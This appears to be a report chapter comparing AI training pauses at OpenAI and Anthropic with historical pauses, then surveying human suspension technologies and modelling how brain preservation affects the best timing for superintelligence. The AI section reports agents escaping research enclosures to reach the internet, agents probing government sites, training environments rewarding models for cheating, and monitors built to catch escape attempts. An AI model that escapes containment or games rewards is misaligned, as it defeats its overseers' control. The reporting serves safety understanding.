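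The company's largest planned run of this training stayed on hold for longer, while smaller runs continued. Before restarting it, OpenAI wanted stronger barriers between its models and the internet, closer monitoring, and better evidence that the models would behave as intended. It estimated that the monitoring alone would add about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. The hold had no fixed end date, and Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president at the company, as saying that work would stop for "as long as it takes". According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the hold lasted until 28 August, and even then the company held back some smaller experimental runs.

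OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, which puts the start of the pause at 20 September. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) places the decision hours after a disclosure on 25 September, but that was probably the day the pause was announced.

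OpenAI had promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents escaped their enclosures, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and barred internet access during training.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October, 22 days after the pause ended. That delay was twice as long as the pause itself. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

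Pausing has since become part of OpenAI's routine. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to staff use, and again before public release.

Anthropic's most orderly halt came in April, before the summer's disclosures, when it froze all changes to its *training environments*, the simulated tasks on which its models practise, for about a month. Some of these environments had been rewarding models for cheating. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), staff flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems and restored each one only after fixing it.

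After the summer's disclosures, the company paused training in its higher-risk environments for several weeks while it built a monitor to catch escape attempts. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August. Some environments stayed paused until a person could review them, and others until a better version of the monitor was ready.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company has put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to protect the model's *weights* (the learned numbers that make it work) from theft and to improve its alignment, and no incident prompted the delay.

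UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, and that staff have found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. The delay was still in effect in early December.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and UNN attributes the gap to competition and to investors who want new models quickly.

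### How the exits compare

| Pause | Who enforced it | Exit condition | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists, by consent | Better knowledge of the hazard or a way to contain it, with a meeting to decide | 7 months, then 16 more to the NIH guidelines | Agreement on safeguards |
| Gain-of-function funding | US government, through grants | A new government policy | 38 months | The policy |
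| New Zealand's border | Government, by law | None at first, later vaccination | 28 months | Vaccines, and the failure of elimination |
| OpenAI, summer | The company | New security and alignment requirements | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run | The company judged that it had met them |
| OpenAI, September | The company | Confidence in additional safeguards | 11 days | The company's own tests and repairs |
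| Anthropic, summer | The company | A working monitor, or review by a person | Several weeks | The monitor, for most of the training |
| Anthropic, pretraining | The company | Satisfaction with security and alignment | At least 6 weeks | Still running in early December 2026 |

New Zealand's vaccination target was the easiest to check because the government published the figures, but ministers acted before every district had met it. They had good reasons, since Delta was already spreading and Aucklanders were worn out. Still, people under that much pressure can abandon even a clear condition.

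The companies' conditions are much harder for anyone else to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an opinion newsletter, complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. Its author still believes the company postponed something, because Anthropic also disclosed a delay in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. But Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. That could change, because the company agreed in October to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices, according to UNN.

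Only New Zealand depended mainly on people outside the pause to solve the problem. A worldwide halt to advanced AI would leave no one outside it, so the people under the halt would have to do all the safety research themselves. In this way, it would be more like the recombinant DNA case, in which the biologists who had paused their experiments also designed the safeguards. They could do so because they were still free to work with ordinary bacteria.

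The leaks in each pause came from how it worked. New Zealand's came through the people it still let in. Gain-of-function work continued wherever an official read the definition narrowly or another funder paid for it. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic did not bind their competitors, and each company continued some of its own training. The 1974 moratorium held best, but it restricted the least, covering a few experiments for a few months in a field with almost no commercial products yet.

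By the time New Zealand reopened, vaccination had clearly reduced the danger by making infection much less deadly. OpenAI and Anthropic can point to specific repairs. These are useful because they make it harder for a model to escape, but they are much weaker evidence that an escaped model would behave well. The biologists at Asilomar reduced the danger by promising precautions, and only later learned that most of it had never existed. The gain-of-function pause ended with a new procedure.

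### From months to decades

If we count all three of the older pauses as having held to the end, which is generous in New Zealand's case, they add up to about six years without a breakdown. By the one-in-ten standard that the report applied earlier to nuclear war, that record rules out only breakdown rates above about 38% a year (an illustrative calculation). A pause with a 5% yearly chance of breaking down would have an 86% chance of lasting three years, but only a 10% chance of lasting the 46 years in the earlier worked example. We therefore can't tell from these short cases whether a pause would last that long. They are also famous cases, and nobody keeps a list of the halts that people proposed and then ignored.

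A pause can also become harder to sustain politically as it goes on. New Zealand's government had broad support in 2020 and much less by the time the border opened. Many of the scientists who asked for the 1974 moratorium attended the Asilomar meeting that replaced it, and they could expect to resume their experiments within a year or so. In a pause of several decades, people who had never agreed to it would have to maintain it, and some would spend their whole careers unable to do the work they had trained for.

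A short pause can still be very useful when the problem is a fault that engineers can find. Anthropic checked its environments in a month, and OpenAI's agents found weaknesses in the company's defences in 11 days. Alignment is different because no one has a list of repairs that would solve it. If research continued at a steady rate, a six-week delay would lower the risk even less than the three-month lead in the earlier example.

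Amodei nevertheless calls six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He doesn't see such delays as a step towards a full stop. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes him as calling a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". However, he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

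Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, thinks these delays are far too short. His *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he expects China would have to slow down too. The record supports him on one point, since only the biologists of 1974 got rivals to stop by stopping first, and they asked everyone at once and had little money at stake.

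## How far people can be suspended today

Surgeons can stop a patient's heart and brain activity for about 30 minutes and restart both. In *deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, they cool the patient to around 18 °C to repair a major artery while no blood flows through it. This is the deepest suspension that doctors routinely use on people. The 46-year wait in the earlier worked example is about 800,000 times as long as those 30 minutes.

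Researchers are working on three methods that might go further. Torpor leaves the body's chemistry running, and animals recover from it completely. Embryos, thin slices of tissue and a few small organs have worked again after cryopreservation, but no whole mammal has. Structural brain preservation uses chemicals to lock the brain's molecules in place. This kills every cell, and nobody knows how to undo it.

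### Torpor

A hibernating animal saves energy mainly by no longer keeping itself warm. As a ground squirrel enters torpor, its hypothalamus, the brain region that controls body temperature, sets a much lower target. The squirrel stops burning fat for heat and cools down. Its mitochondria, the parts of cells that turn food and oxygen into usable energy, also slow. According to *Mechanisms of energy metabolism reprogramming and homeostasis maintenance in overwintering hibernating animals*, a 2026 review, this slowing matters most at the start, before the body has cooled much. The cold then slows the remaining chemistry. A small hibernator can cool to about 5 °C and live on a few percent of its normal energy.

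Every week or two, a hibernating ground squirrel warms itself almost to its normal temperature, stays warm for much of a day and cools again. These warm spells use up most of its winter fat, and biologists still disagree about why the animal needs them. *Turn it off and on again*, a review of torpor, reports that entering torpor and warming up activate different parts of the hypothalamus. To suspend people this way, researchers will probably have to learn to control both processes.

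Mice don't hibernate, but they enter torpor for a few hours when food is short. In 2020 Tohru Takahashi and colleagues in Japan put mice into a state much closer to hibernation. They altered a group of hypothalamic neurons, which they named Q neurons, so that a drug would activate them. The mice became still, cooled by more than 10 °C and used far less oxygen. The state can last more than 48 hours, and *Thermal challenge and food intake* notes that the team found no damage to organs or tissue. The method also worked in rats, which do not normally enter torpor.

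In *Optogenetic induction of hibernation-like state with modified human Opsin4 in mice*, Takahashi, Hirano and colleagues (2022) replaced the drug with a light-sensitive protein. This gave them finer control over timing and let them hold the state for at least 24 hours with dim blue light. In *Circadian rhythms remain temperature compensated during a Q neuron–induced hibernation-like state*, Hirano, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) kept mice at a core and brain temperature of about 25 °C. The animals' daily body clock still ran at roughly its usual speed, so the state evidently doesn't slow everything equally.

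All of these experiments required researchers to change genes inside the brain. Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Induction of a torpor-like hypothermic and hypometabolic state in rodents by ultrasound*, avoided that by aiming ultrasound through the skull at the same region of the hypothalamus. Their mice cooled by about 3 °C, and their heart rate fell by almost half. The team kept the mice in this state for more than 24 hours by repeating the ultrasound whenever their body temperature rose. The mice returned to normal afterwards. Rats also cooled, but only by a degree or two.

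Nobody has induced torpor in a human. It may be possible, because the fat-tailed dwarf lemur, also a primate, hibernates for months. But a person weighs nearly 3,000 times as much as a mouse and loses heat far more slowly, so doctors would probably have to cool the body from outside as well. They would also have to protect the heart, which can lose its rhythm below about 28 °C.

### Cooling patients

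Doctors can cool people without torpor, but they have to overcome the body's attempts to warm itself. A rule of thumb gives the benefit. Each 10 °C of cooling divides the metabolic rate by a factor called Q10, usually between 2 and 3:

rate at temperature T = normal rate × Q10^((T - 37)/10)

At 37 °C the brain survives for roughly five minutes without blood. If its metabolic rate falls by a factor of 2.5 for every 10 °C of cooling (a Q10 of 2.5), it should survive for about 28 minutes at 18 °C, close to what surgeons achieve, and for about an hour at 10 °C. Even at 0 °C, it would survive for only about two and a half hours (illustrative calculations). Cooling alone can therefore protect the brain for long enough to operate, but not for long enough to wait out a famine.

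*Emergency preservation* is an attempt to use that hour. *Development of the emergency preservation and resuscitation for cardiac arrest from trauma clinical trial* (Tisherman, Alam and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial of it designed for people whose hearts stop because they are bleeding to death. The medical team flushes ice-cold salt water into the aorta, the body's main artery. Surgeons then close the wound, and a heart-lung machine rewarms the patient. According to *Emergency preservation and resuscitation for cardiac arrest from trauma* (2022), large animals cooled to 10 °C have recovered normally after up to two hours without circulation.

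The trial was meant to compare ten treated patients with ten who received standard care. In 2019, The Scientist's *Doctors Test if Rapid Chilling Can Save Trauma Patients’ Lives* reported that at least one patient had undergone the procedure. The trial's registry entry, reproduced in Tundra Space's *Emergency Preservation and Resuscitation (EPR) for Cardiac Arrest From Trauma*, lists it as terminated, with a completion date of 21 November 2025. The entry gives no reason for the termination and no results, so it remains unclear whether the procedure saves people. *Emergency preservation and resuscitation in exsanguination cardiac arrest*, a 2026 review for military doctors by Remondelli, Nye and colleagues, still treats the procedure as a possible future tool.

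Milder cooling can last longer. In the ICECAP trial, 71 American hospitals cooled 1,158 adults to 33 °C for between 6 and 72 hours after their hearts had stopped outside hospital. By the rule above, cooling to 33 °C reduces metabolism by only about 30%. AJMC, a medical news outlet, reports that longer cooling did not improve the patients' outcomes. Their brains were already injured, so the trial is weak evidence about suspending healthy people. It gives a better reason to be cautious about animal results, because cooling protects the brain very well in experimental models while trials in adults have conflicted, according to Critical Care Reviews, which dates the trial's publication to August 2026.

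### What a sleeper would need

A person in torpor would still burn fuel, use oxygen and produce waste. The best animal model for torpor in a large body is the black bear, which can hibernate for up to seven months without eating or drinking. Its body stays at 30 °C or warmer and uses about a quarter of its normal resting energy.

If people could do the same, an adult who needs 1,600 kilocalories a day at rest would need only 400, and 15 kilograms of body fat would last about 290 days. A 46-year wait would use the energy in 870 kilograms of fat. Even if metabolism fell to a twentieth of normal, it would use the energy in about 175 kilograms. These calculations are illustrative, but they show that anyone suspended for years would need a feeding tube and caretakers to supply it.

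Feeding people who lie still for months is easier than protecting their bodies. They lose muscle and bone, and develop blood clots and pressure sores. Bears largely avoid these problems, but researchers don't yet know how to give humans the same protection. Cold also weakens the immune system. People would keep ageing as well. If ageing slowed as much as metabolism, which nobody has shown in people, someone hibernating like a bear for 46 years would age by more than 11 years.

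Torpor is therefore best suited to threats that pass within a season or a few years, such as the failed harvests after a nuclear war. It might also help people survive radiation from the war. *Sedative Agents, Synthetic Torpor, and Long-Haul Space Travel*, a systematic review, describes experiments in which cooled hamsters and hibernating squirrels lived longer after irradiation than active animals did.

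### Glass instead of ice

Below about −120 °C, molecules in suitably treated tissue practically stop moving. The tissue then needs no food or oxygen and doesn't age, so time in storage hardly matters. Almost all the danger comes from cooling and rewarming.

Ordinary freezing damages tissue because ice crystals tear it, and because the growing ice concentrates salt in the remaining liquid, which draws water out of the cells. *Vitrification* avoids ice by replacing much of the water with *cryoprotectants*, chemicals that work like antifreeze, and cooling the tissue quickly enough that the liquid sets as a glass before crystals can form.

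Fertility clinics routinely vitrify human eggs and embryos, and embryos can also survive older slow-freezing methods. In July 2025 an American woman gave birth to a baby from an embryo that had spent about 30 years in storage. This is the longest suspension from which a human being has emerged alive. But an embryo at that stage is smaller than a grain of sand, so chemicals reach all of its cells within minutes and it cools almost evenly.

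Adult brain tissue is much harder to preserve. German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026), in *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, worked with 0.35-millimetre-thick slices of mouse brain containing the hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories. FAU's *Extremely deep-frozen region of brain can process electrical learning stimuli again* (2026), a statement from the team's university, explains that earlier vitrification methods tore apart the network of neurons even where individual cells survived.

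The team needed enough cryoprotectant to prevent ice, but not so much that it poisoned the tissue. Slices recovered only when cryoprotectants made up at least 57% of the final solution, and it took 58% to prevent all ice during cooling. At 65%, the tissue's resting use of oxygen fell to less than half of normal. The team chose 59%. They added the chemicals in steps, because a sudden increase makes cells shrink, and removed them in steps, because a sudden drop can make cells swell. To prevent cracks, they let each slice set on a cold copper cylinder before moving it into liquid nitrogen.

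The slices spent between ten minutes and seven days in storage. After rewarming, they used about 24% less oxygen than fresh tissue. Slices that received the same cryoprotectants without deep cooling used about 22% less, so the cryoprotectants caused nearly all of the drop.

The neurons signalled to each other again, although the strongest responses were weaker than normal. The team then tested *long-term potentiation*, the lasting strengthening of a connection after intense use, which neuroscientists regard as a basis of learning. In one pathway, signals strengthened by 38% in the stored slices and 58% in fresh ones, a difference that could be due to chance in samples of seven and eight slices. In another, signals strengthened by 48% in the stored slices and 25% in fresh ones.

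This is the best evidence so far that an adult mammal's brain tissue can work again after its molecules have stopped moving. It shows that the connections could still change, but it doesn't show that they kept anything the mouse had learned. The team also vitrified whole mouse brains inside the skull, but did not revive a mouse. Alexander German told BBC Science Focus that the work was "not a demonstration of whole-organism cryostasis" (*We’re closer than ever to bringing back life from cryogenic freezing*).

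The evidence that memory can survive suspension comes from nematode worms. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* (2026) describes an experiment in which the worms learned a behaviour, were vitrified and still showed the behaviour after revival. One of the paper's authors ran the experiment, and nobody has independently replicated it. The worm has about 300 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion.

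Human neurons can survive vitrification too, at least in small clusters. *Cryopreservation of human cortical organoids using vitrification* (2026) reports that after rewarming, vitrified *organoids*, small balls of brain tissue grown from stem cells, had similar electrical activity to untreated ones. Preliminary evidence suggests that they can last more than a year in storage.

### Why nobody has revived a large mammal

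The mouse brain slices cooled at about 130 °C a second. The centre of a three-litre bag of fluid, about the size a human liver would need, cools roughly 16,000 times more slowly because heat has to travel farther to reach the surface.

In *Physical vitrification and nanowarming at liter-scale CPA volumes* (2025), Gangwar, Han and colleagues tested whether litre-scale volumes of cryoprotectant can turn to glass. A mixture called VS55 must cool by about 2.5 °C a minute to avoid ice, and it froze even in half-litre bags. A stronger mixture, M22, needs to cool by only about 0.1 °C a minute, and three litres of it turned to glass without freezing.

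Cooling the outside faster would not solve the problem, because glass cracks when one part contracts before another. The team kept temperature differences in the glass below 20 °C by holding the three-litre bag at −122 °C for nearly nine hours before cooling it further. The whole process took 12.5 hours.

A human torso would be near the limit even for M22. The centre of the three-litre bag, which was 10.5 centimetres thick, cooled by about 0.5 °C a minute. As an illustration, if the cooling rate is inversely proportional to the square of the thickness, the centre of a torso 22 centimetres thick would cool by about 0.11 °C a minute, which is barely fast enough.

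Rewarming must be faster than cooling, because tiny ice crystals that were harmless in the glass can grow as it softens. Heating an organ from outside would melt the surface while the centre was still brittle. Surgeons and engineers at the University of Minnesota have developed a method called *nanowarming*, which fills an organ's blood vessels with iron oxide particles before it is cooled. A rapidly alternating magnetic field later heats the particles, which warm the organ from within.

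The method has worked for rat kidneys. *In vivo toxicity assessment of silica-coated iron oxide nanoparticles for nanowarming* (2026) cites a transplanted kidney that, after up to 100 days in storage, kept a rat alive as its only kidney. *Scalable Purification of Iron Oxide Nanoparticles for Organ Cryopreservation and Transplantation* (2025) reports further successful transplants from the same group.

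At the scale of human organs, Gangwar and colleagues rewarmed two litres of M22 in about two minutes, but without an organ in it. They also vitrified pig livers with almost no ice, but did not rewarm them. Their magnetic coil heats about 2.5 litres evenly, whereas an adult's body is around 70 litres.

In a whole body, every vital organ would have to survive the same treatment. Organs take up cryoprotectants at different speeds, so an exposure long enough for one may poison another. The brain also shrinks, because water leaves it through the blood vessel walls faster than cryoprotectants can enter. *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, a critical reading of recent work by the cryobiologist Greg Fahy and his colleagues, notes that a brain can lose half its weight this way. Practitioners take the shrinkage as a sign that the chemicals got in.

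No whole mammal has been revived from the temperatures needed for long storage. The closest anyone has come was in the 1950s, when British researchers cooled hamsters until up to about half of their body water had frozen, and revived many of them about an hour later. The hamsters' core temperature stayed within about a degree of freezing.

### Preserving the brain's structure

Chemical fixation is meant to hold cells in place rather than keep them alive, in the hope that their arrangement stores a person's memories and character.

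In *aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation*, which Robert McIntyre and Greg Fahy published in 2015, technicians first pump glutaraldehyde, a chemical related to formaldehyde, through the brain's blood vessels. It links neighbouring proteins together, so the tissue can no longer decay in the usual way. The technicians then add cryoprotectants and cool the brain to about −135 °C. Because the cells are already dead, the toxicity that troubled German's team no longer matters.

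The Brain Preservation Foundation, a non-profit, offered a prize for preserving a large mammal's *connectome*, the complete pattern of connections between its neurons. McIntyre won it in 2018 with a pig brain. The foundation published the electron microscope images in *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images*.

Researchers can start the procedure on an anaesthetised animal while its heart is still beating, but for humans they have to wait for legal death. Clots then form and small vessels close, so the fixative can't reach the whole brain. Nectome, a company in Portland, Oregon, that McIntyre co-founded, has spent years adapting the method to this delay. In March 2026 Aurelia Song and colleagues reported, in a paper released before peer review, that they had preserved a pig's whole brain after its heart had stopped.

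Future Timeline (2026) reports that the flushing has to begin within about 14 minutes of cardiac arrest. When it began in time, the researchers found intact membranes and clear *synapses* (the contacts between neurons), and could follow the neurons' branches in three-dimensional images. Hoodline's *Portland Brain Freezing Startup Plots Leap From Pig To People* (2026) says that the team inserts a catheter about ten minutes after arrest, and that the company is preparing to offer the procedure to terminally ill people.

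Most people don't die with a surgical team ready to begin within 14 minutes, so the method fits best with medical assistance in dying, where the patient and doctors agree on a time. Nectome gives its own account of the evidence in a LessWrong post, *What's the distinction between a pre-mortem process and a Medical Aid In Dying post-mortem one?* The post mentions outside microscopists and a live demonstration on a rat for Andrew Critch, co-founder of a fund that supports work on humanity's survival. Critch then recommended the company for an investment, which it received. This outside scrutiny is useful, but other laboratories still need to repeat the pig result.

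Longer delays visibly damage the brain. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* (2026) describes a case in which pathologists removed and fixed a woman's brain about 20 hours after her death. Synapses were still recognisable in a small sample, but the surrounding tissue was full of holes.

Fahy and his colleagues want to vitrify brains without fixing them, which would leave open the possibility of restarting the same cells. They examined brain samples from a 73-year-old cancer patient who had gone two days with too little oxygen before death and three hours without circulation after it. The samples spent four years in liquid nitrogen. According to *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, the cells regained their general shape when the team partly reversed the shrinkage, but the team checked this only with a light microscope. The team's electron microscope images show tissue too compressed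 to tell whether the connections could be traced.

Fixation may also make storage easier. Future Timeline reports that brains prepared by Nectome's method could be kept at about −35 °C, which an industrial freezer can maintain, whereas liquid nitrogen boils away and must be replaced. But molecules still move slowly at −35 °C, so anyone planning a century of storage would have to rely on predictions about how fast fixed tissue changes. Either way, an organisation has to keep paying for cooling.

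### What revival would take

Nobody can carry out either of the two broad ideas for revival. One is to repair the original brain, which would mean undoing the chemical links throughout the tissue, replacing or restarting the cells, and providing a body. No existing tool can repair a brain molecule by molecule.

The other is *whole brain emulation*, which would mean scanning the preserved brain and running a copy of its workings on a computer. Researchers have mapped the connections of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many. In 2024, images of one cubic millimetre of human brain took up 1.4 million gigabytes. At that rate, images of a whole brain would take up nearly two trillion gigabytes (an illustrative calculation).

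More computing power would not settle a dispute described in *Biostasis*, a 2024 research roadmap, over whether copying the brain's computations is enough or the machine's parts must also affect one another physically as neurons do. Even a perfect copy might be a new person with the dead person's memories.

Both ideas also assume that a brain with no activity still contains its memories. McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Structural brain preservation*, give several reasons to think so. Patients keep their memories after deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, which stops their brain activity, and so do some avalanche survivors whose hearts stopped in the cold. Long-term memory therefore doesn't need continuous brain activity. This is good evidence that memories have a lasting physical basis, but it doesn't show which structures preservation has to save.

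### What neuroscientists and physicians think

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists. Of these, 33 had published on the physical traces of memory, and the other 279 came from the lists of a conference on computational neuroscience. About 70% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and in the strength of those connections. The respondents did not agree on how much detail someone would need to capture to read a memory.

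The researchers also asked how likely it was that a brain successfully preserved by McIntyre and Fahy's method "would retain sufficient information to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories". The median answer was 41%, but answers clustered around 10% and 75%. The median was 30% among the memory specialists and 50% in the conference group, a difference that could be due to chance.

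The median respondent gave a 40% probability that a working emulation could in theory be made from a preserved brain. This was nearly the same as for decoding a few memories, although an emulation would need far more information. The median rose to 62% if researchers had also recorded the electrical activity of the person's brain cells before preservation. The median respondent expected the first human emulation around 2125, with a 10% chance of one by 2075. If the 2125 estimate is right, someone preserved today might have to wait a century.

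Only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the conference group responded to the survey, although the invitation did not say that it would ask about preserved brains. Kendziorra works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in the subject.

The same three researchers then surveyed 334 American physicians in October 2025 for *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026). They described a patient whose preservation began within minutes of cardiac arrest and left the brain intact down to its synapses and key molecules. They asked how likely it was that the brain still held "a significant amount" of the information behind memory and personality, enough that future technology, however distant, might revive the patient. The median answer was 25.5%. When asked whether preservation could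 plausibly allow some form of revival, 28% of the physicians found it plausible and 47% implausible.

The paper compares the 25.5% with the success rates of accepted emergency treatments, such as the 22% of people given resuscitation after a cardiac arrest outside hospital who survive long enough to be admitted. The comparison is misleading, even though the paper acknowledges that the uncertainty is of a different kind. The 22% comes from counting survivors, whereas the 25.5% is doctors' guess at the chance that a perfectly preserved brain would contain enough information. That guess doesn't allow for a botched procedure, a failed freezer or a future in which nobody learns to revive people, so the chance that a particular patient will live again must be lower. Neither survey measures that chance.

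The physicians were more supportive of helping patients who choose preservation. About 71% would allow doctors to give a dying patient an anti-clotting drug purely to improve preservation. For patients receiving medical assistance in dying, 44% would let preservation begin once the patient was unconscious but before the heart stopped, and 29% would not. The authors know of no country where this is legal.

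### The record so far

The table gives the longest durations for which each method has worked, including the animal results. In the last row, only the structure survives.

| Method | Longest demonstrated duration | Reversible? | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural hibernation | About 11 months in edible dormice, with warm spells | Yes, without help | Body fat and a safe shelter |
| Induced torpor | More than 48 hours in mice | Yes, with no visible damage | Temperature control, food for long stays, nursing |
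| Deep cooling with the heart stopped | About 30 minutes routinely in people, up to 2 hours in large animals | Yes, with a heart-lung machine | A full surgical team |
| Cryopreservation of embryos | About 30 years in humans | Yes | Liquid nitrogen |
| Cryopreservation of organs | Up to 100 days for rat kidneys | Yes, after transplant | Deep cold, then rapid and even rewarming |
| Cryopreservation of adult brain tissue | 7 days for mouse brain slices | Mostly, for the functions tested | Deep cold |
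| Cryopreservation of a whole mammal | None | No | Deep cold |
| Structural brain preservation | Decades untested, since the method dates from 2015 | No | Deep cold, or possibly a freezer at −35 °C |

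## Preserving the dying so that others can wait

Nobody can yet revive a preserved brain, but preservation might make waiting easier long before anyone can. The main person-affecting reason to hurry towards superintelligence is that people who die this year can't benefit from a cure that arrives next year. If the dying had a fair chance of revival, a delay would harm them less, and everyone else could take more time over the dangerous step of building superintelligence.

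### Less reason to hurry

Zeleznikow-Johnston makes this case in *Brain Preservation as Existential Risk Reduction* (2026), which the Cryonics Society considers unusually original but "not a research result". He begins with AI companies' promises. In August 2026 Amodei wrote that curing most human disease would become possible in about five to ten years, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said that AI might help cure all disease within a decade or so. If they are right, getting the cures a year sooner would save more than 60 million people.

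A system able to do this might also kill everyone. Someone who cares only about people now alive therefore faces the same choice as the patient in Bostrom's surgery comparison. The more certain the patient is to die without the operation, the greater the risk worth taking.

Zeleznikow-Johnston wants to make death less certain. A person who was sure of being around in fifty years, with or without superintelligence, would have little reason to risk launching it early. Preservation offers a weaker form of that assurance. In surveys he helped to run, neuroscientists put its chances at about 40% and physicians at about 25%. He expects both estimates to rise if someone decodes a memory from a preserved brain.

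He finds money and power more plausible motives for the heads of AI companies than saving lives, since they are middle-aged and have decades left. But "people are dying" is respectable to say in public, and he thinks it may be one of the most effective arguments against slowing down.

Preservation would therefore remove a justification for racing but not the main motive, because companies would still want to win even if every hospital offered preservation. Any benefit would have to come through voters, officials and employees who would accept a delay if they no longer thought it condemned the sick. That is plausible, but Zeleznikow-Johnston offers no evidence that the prospect of preservation changes anyone's view of how fast AI should advance.

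### Adding revival to Bostrom's model

Bostrom left preservation out of his paper on timing, but in a later discussion with readers he agreed that progress in cryonics would lengthen the wait that is best for existing people. A small extension of his model shows by how much, though all the results below are illustrative.

Let q be the chance that someone who dies during the wait goes into storage and later comes back. In the original model, people reach the era after superintelligence only if they live until the launch, which has a probability of e^(-m0·t). Now a fraction q of those who die reach it too, so the chance becomes

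q + (1 - q)·e^(-m0·t)

The expected number of years left to a person alive today is then

E(t) = (1 - e^(-m0·t))/m0 + [q + (1 - q)·e^(-m0·t)] × (1 - p0·e^(-rt)) × 1/m1

This assumes that revival requires a successful launch, that nothing goes wrong in storage, and that revived people live as long as everyone else. Setting the rate of change to zero shows when to stop waiting. If p is the launch risk at time t, that moment comes when

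p × [r·(1 - q + q·e^(m0·t)) + (1 - q)·m0] = (1 - q)·m0 - m1

When q is zero, this gives Bostrom's formula. Otherwise, there is no simple formula for t, but a computer can solve for it. The table starts from a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year. The last column also discounts future life by 3% a year.

| Chance of revival, q | Best wait | Risk at launch | Best wait with a 3% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
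| 0 | 9.4 years | 18.6% | 11.3 years |
| 10% | 10.4 years | 16.6% | 12.1 years |
| 25% | 12.4 years | 13.5% | 13.1 years |
| 50% | 17.3 years | 8.0% | 14.9 years |
| 75% | 26.8 years | 3.0% | 16.5 years |
| 90% | 41.4 years | 0.6% | 17.3 years |

A modest chance of revival changes the best wait very little. If the chance is 25%, three-quarters of the people who die during the wait are still lost, so a year of delay does about three-quarters as much harm as before. Research cuts the launch risk by a quarter in less than three years, and after that, waiting longer again does more harm than good. By the same reasoning, halving the harm from delay justifies about 6.6 more years of waiting, and cutting it to a tenth justifies about 22. The waits in the table are somewhat longer because people in storage also benefit from a safer launch.

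Three extra years still reduce the risk at launch by about five percentage points, which matters a great deal to anyone who cares about humanity's future. Existing people benefit mostly from the chance of revival itself. A 25% chance raises average remaining life expectancy from about 910 years to 969 even if the launch date stays the same, and moving the launch to the new best date adds only another ten.

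When the starting risk is lower, preservation may not change the decision. In the earlier example with a 20% risk and 5% yearly progress, existing people did best to launch at once. That remains true unless q is above about 45%, and even at 50% their best wait is just under two years.

Impatience also limits how much preservation lengthens the best wait. Preserved people don't miss the later era, but they still reach it late. With a 3% discount, even a 90% chance of revival adds only six years to the best wait. Bostrom found a similar limit when he let the ordinary death rate fall to 1 in 1,400 a year once a system was ready for release. The best pauses grew only moderately with a 3% discount, partly because most of the safety progress came early, though some grew much longer with a 1.5% discount. However, people in storage wouldn't feel the time passing, so someone who discounts the future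 only because they dislike waiting would have less reason to discount the years after revival.

### A selfish reason to protect the future

Preservation might also change how people treat threats that will arrive after their deaths. In *Life-Suspending Technologies, Cryonics, and Catastrophic Risks*, the philosopher Andrea Sauchelli uses the term *generational egoism* for caring mainly or only about one's own generation. He thinks it makes several catastrophes more likely, and takes climate change as his main case.

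His analysis draws on the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. People who burn fossil fuels benefit now, while most of the damage falls on their successors, who have the same incentive to leave further damage to the generations after them. Later generations can't bargain with earlier ones because they can't offer them anything or punish them.

Sauchelli argues that a working method of suspension would weaken each part of this trap. People who slept for long enough would suffer the delayed effects of their own pollution. They would also depend on later generations to wake them, so later generations would have something to offer. An egoist would have a reason to leave a habitable world and a good reputation, since people short of resources might decline to revive someone who had helped cause the shortage. If people could be suspended several times, they would deal with one generation after another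 and have a continuing reason to cooperate.

He says the technology would help only if it works and its users understand the threat. To affect policy, it would also have to reach people with power or become common enough to shape institutions. He claims only that it would reduce some human causes of climate change, and takes no position on whether anyone should sign up with today's cryonics companies.

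Rich people might protect only themselves, for example by paying for a private refuge. Sauchelli replies that even a billionaire would rather wake on a healthy planet than in a bunker. Rich people also couldn't be sure of keeping their wealth, because nobody knows what legal status a revived person would have.

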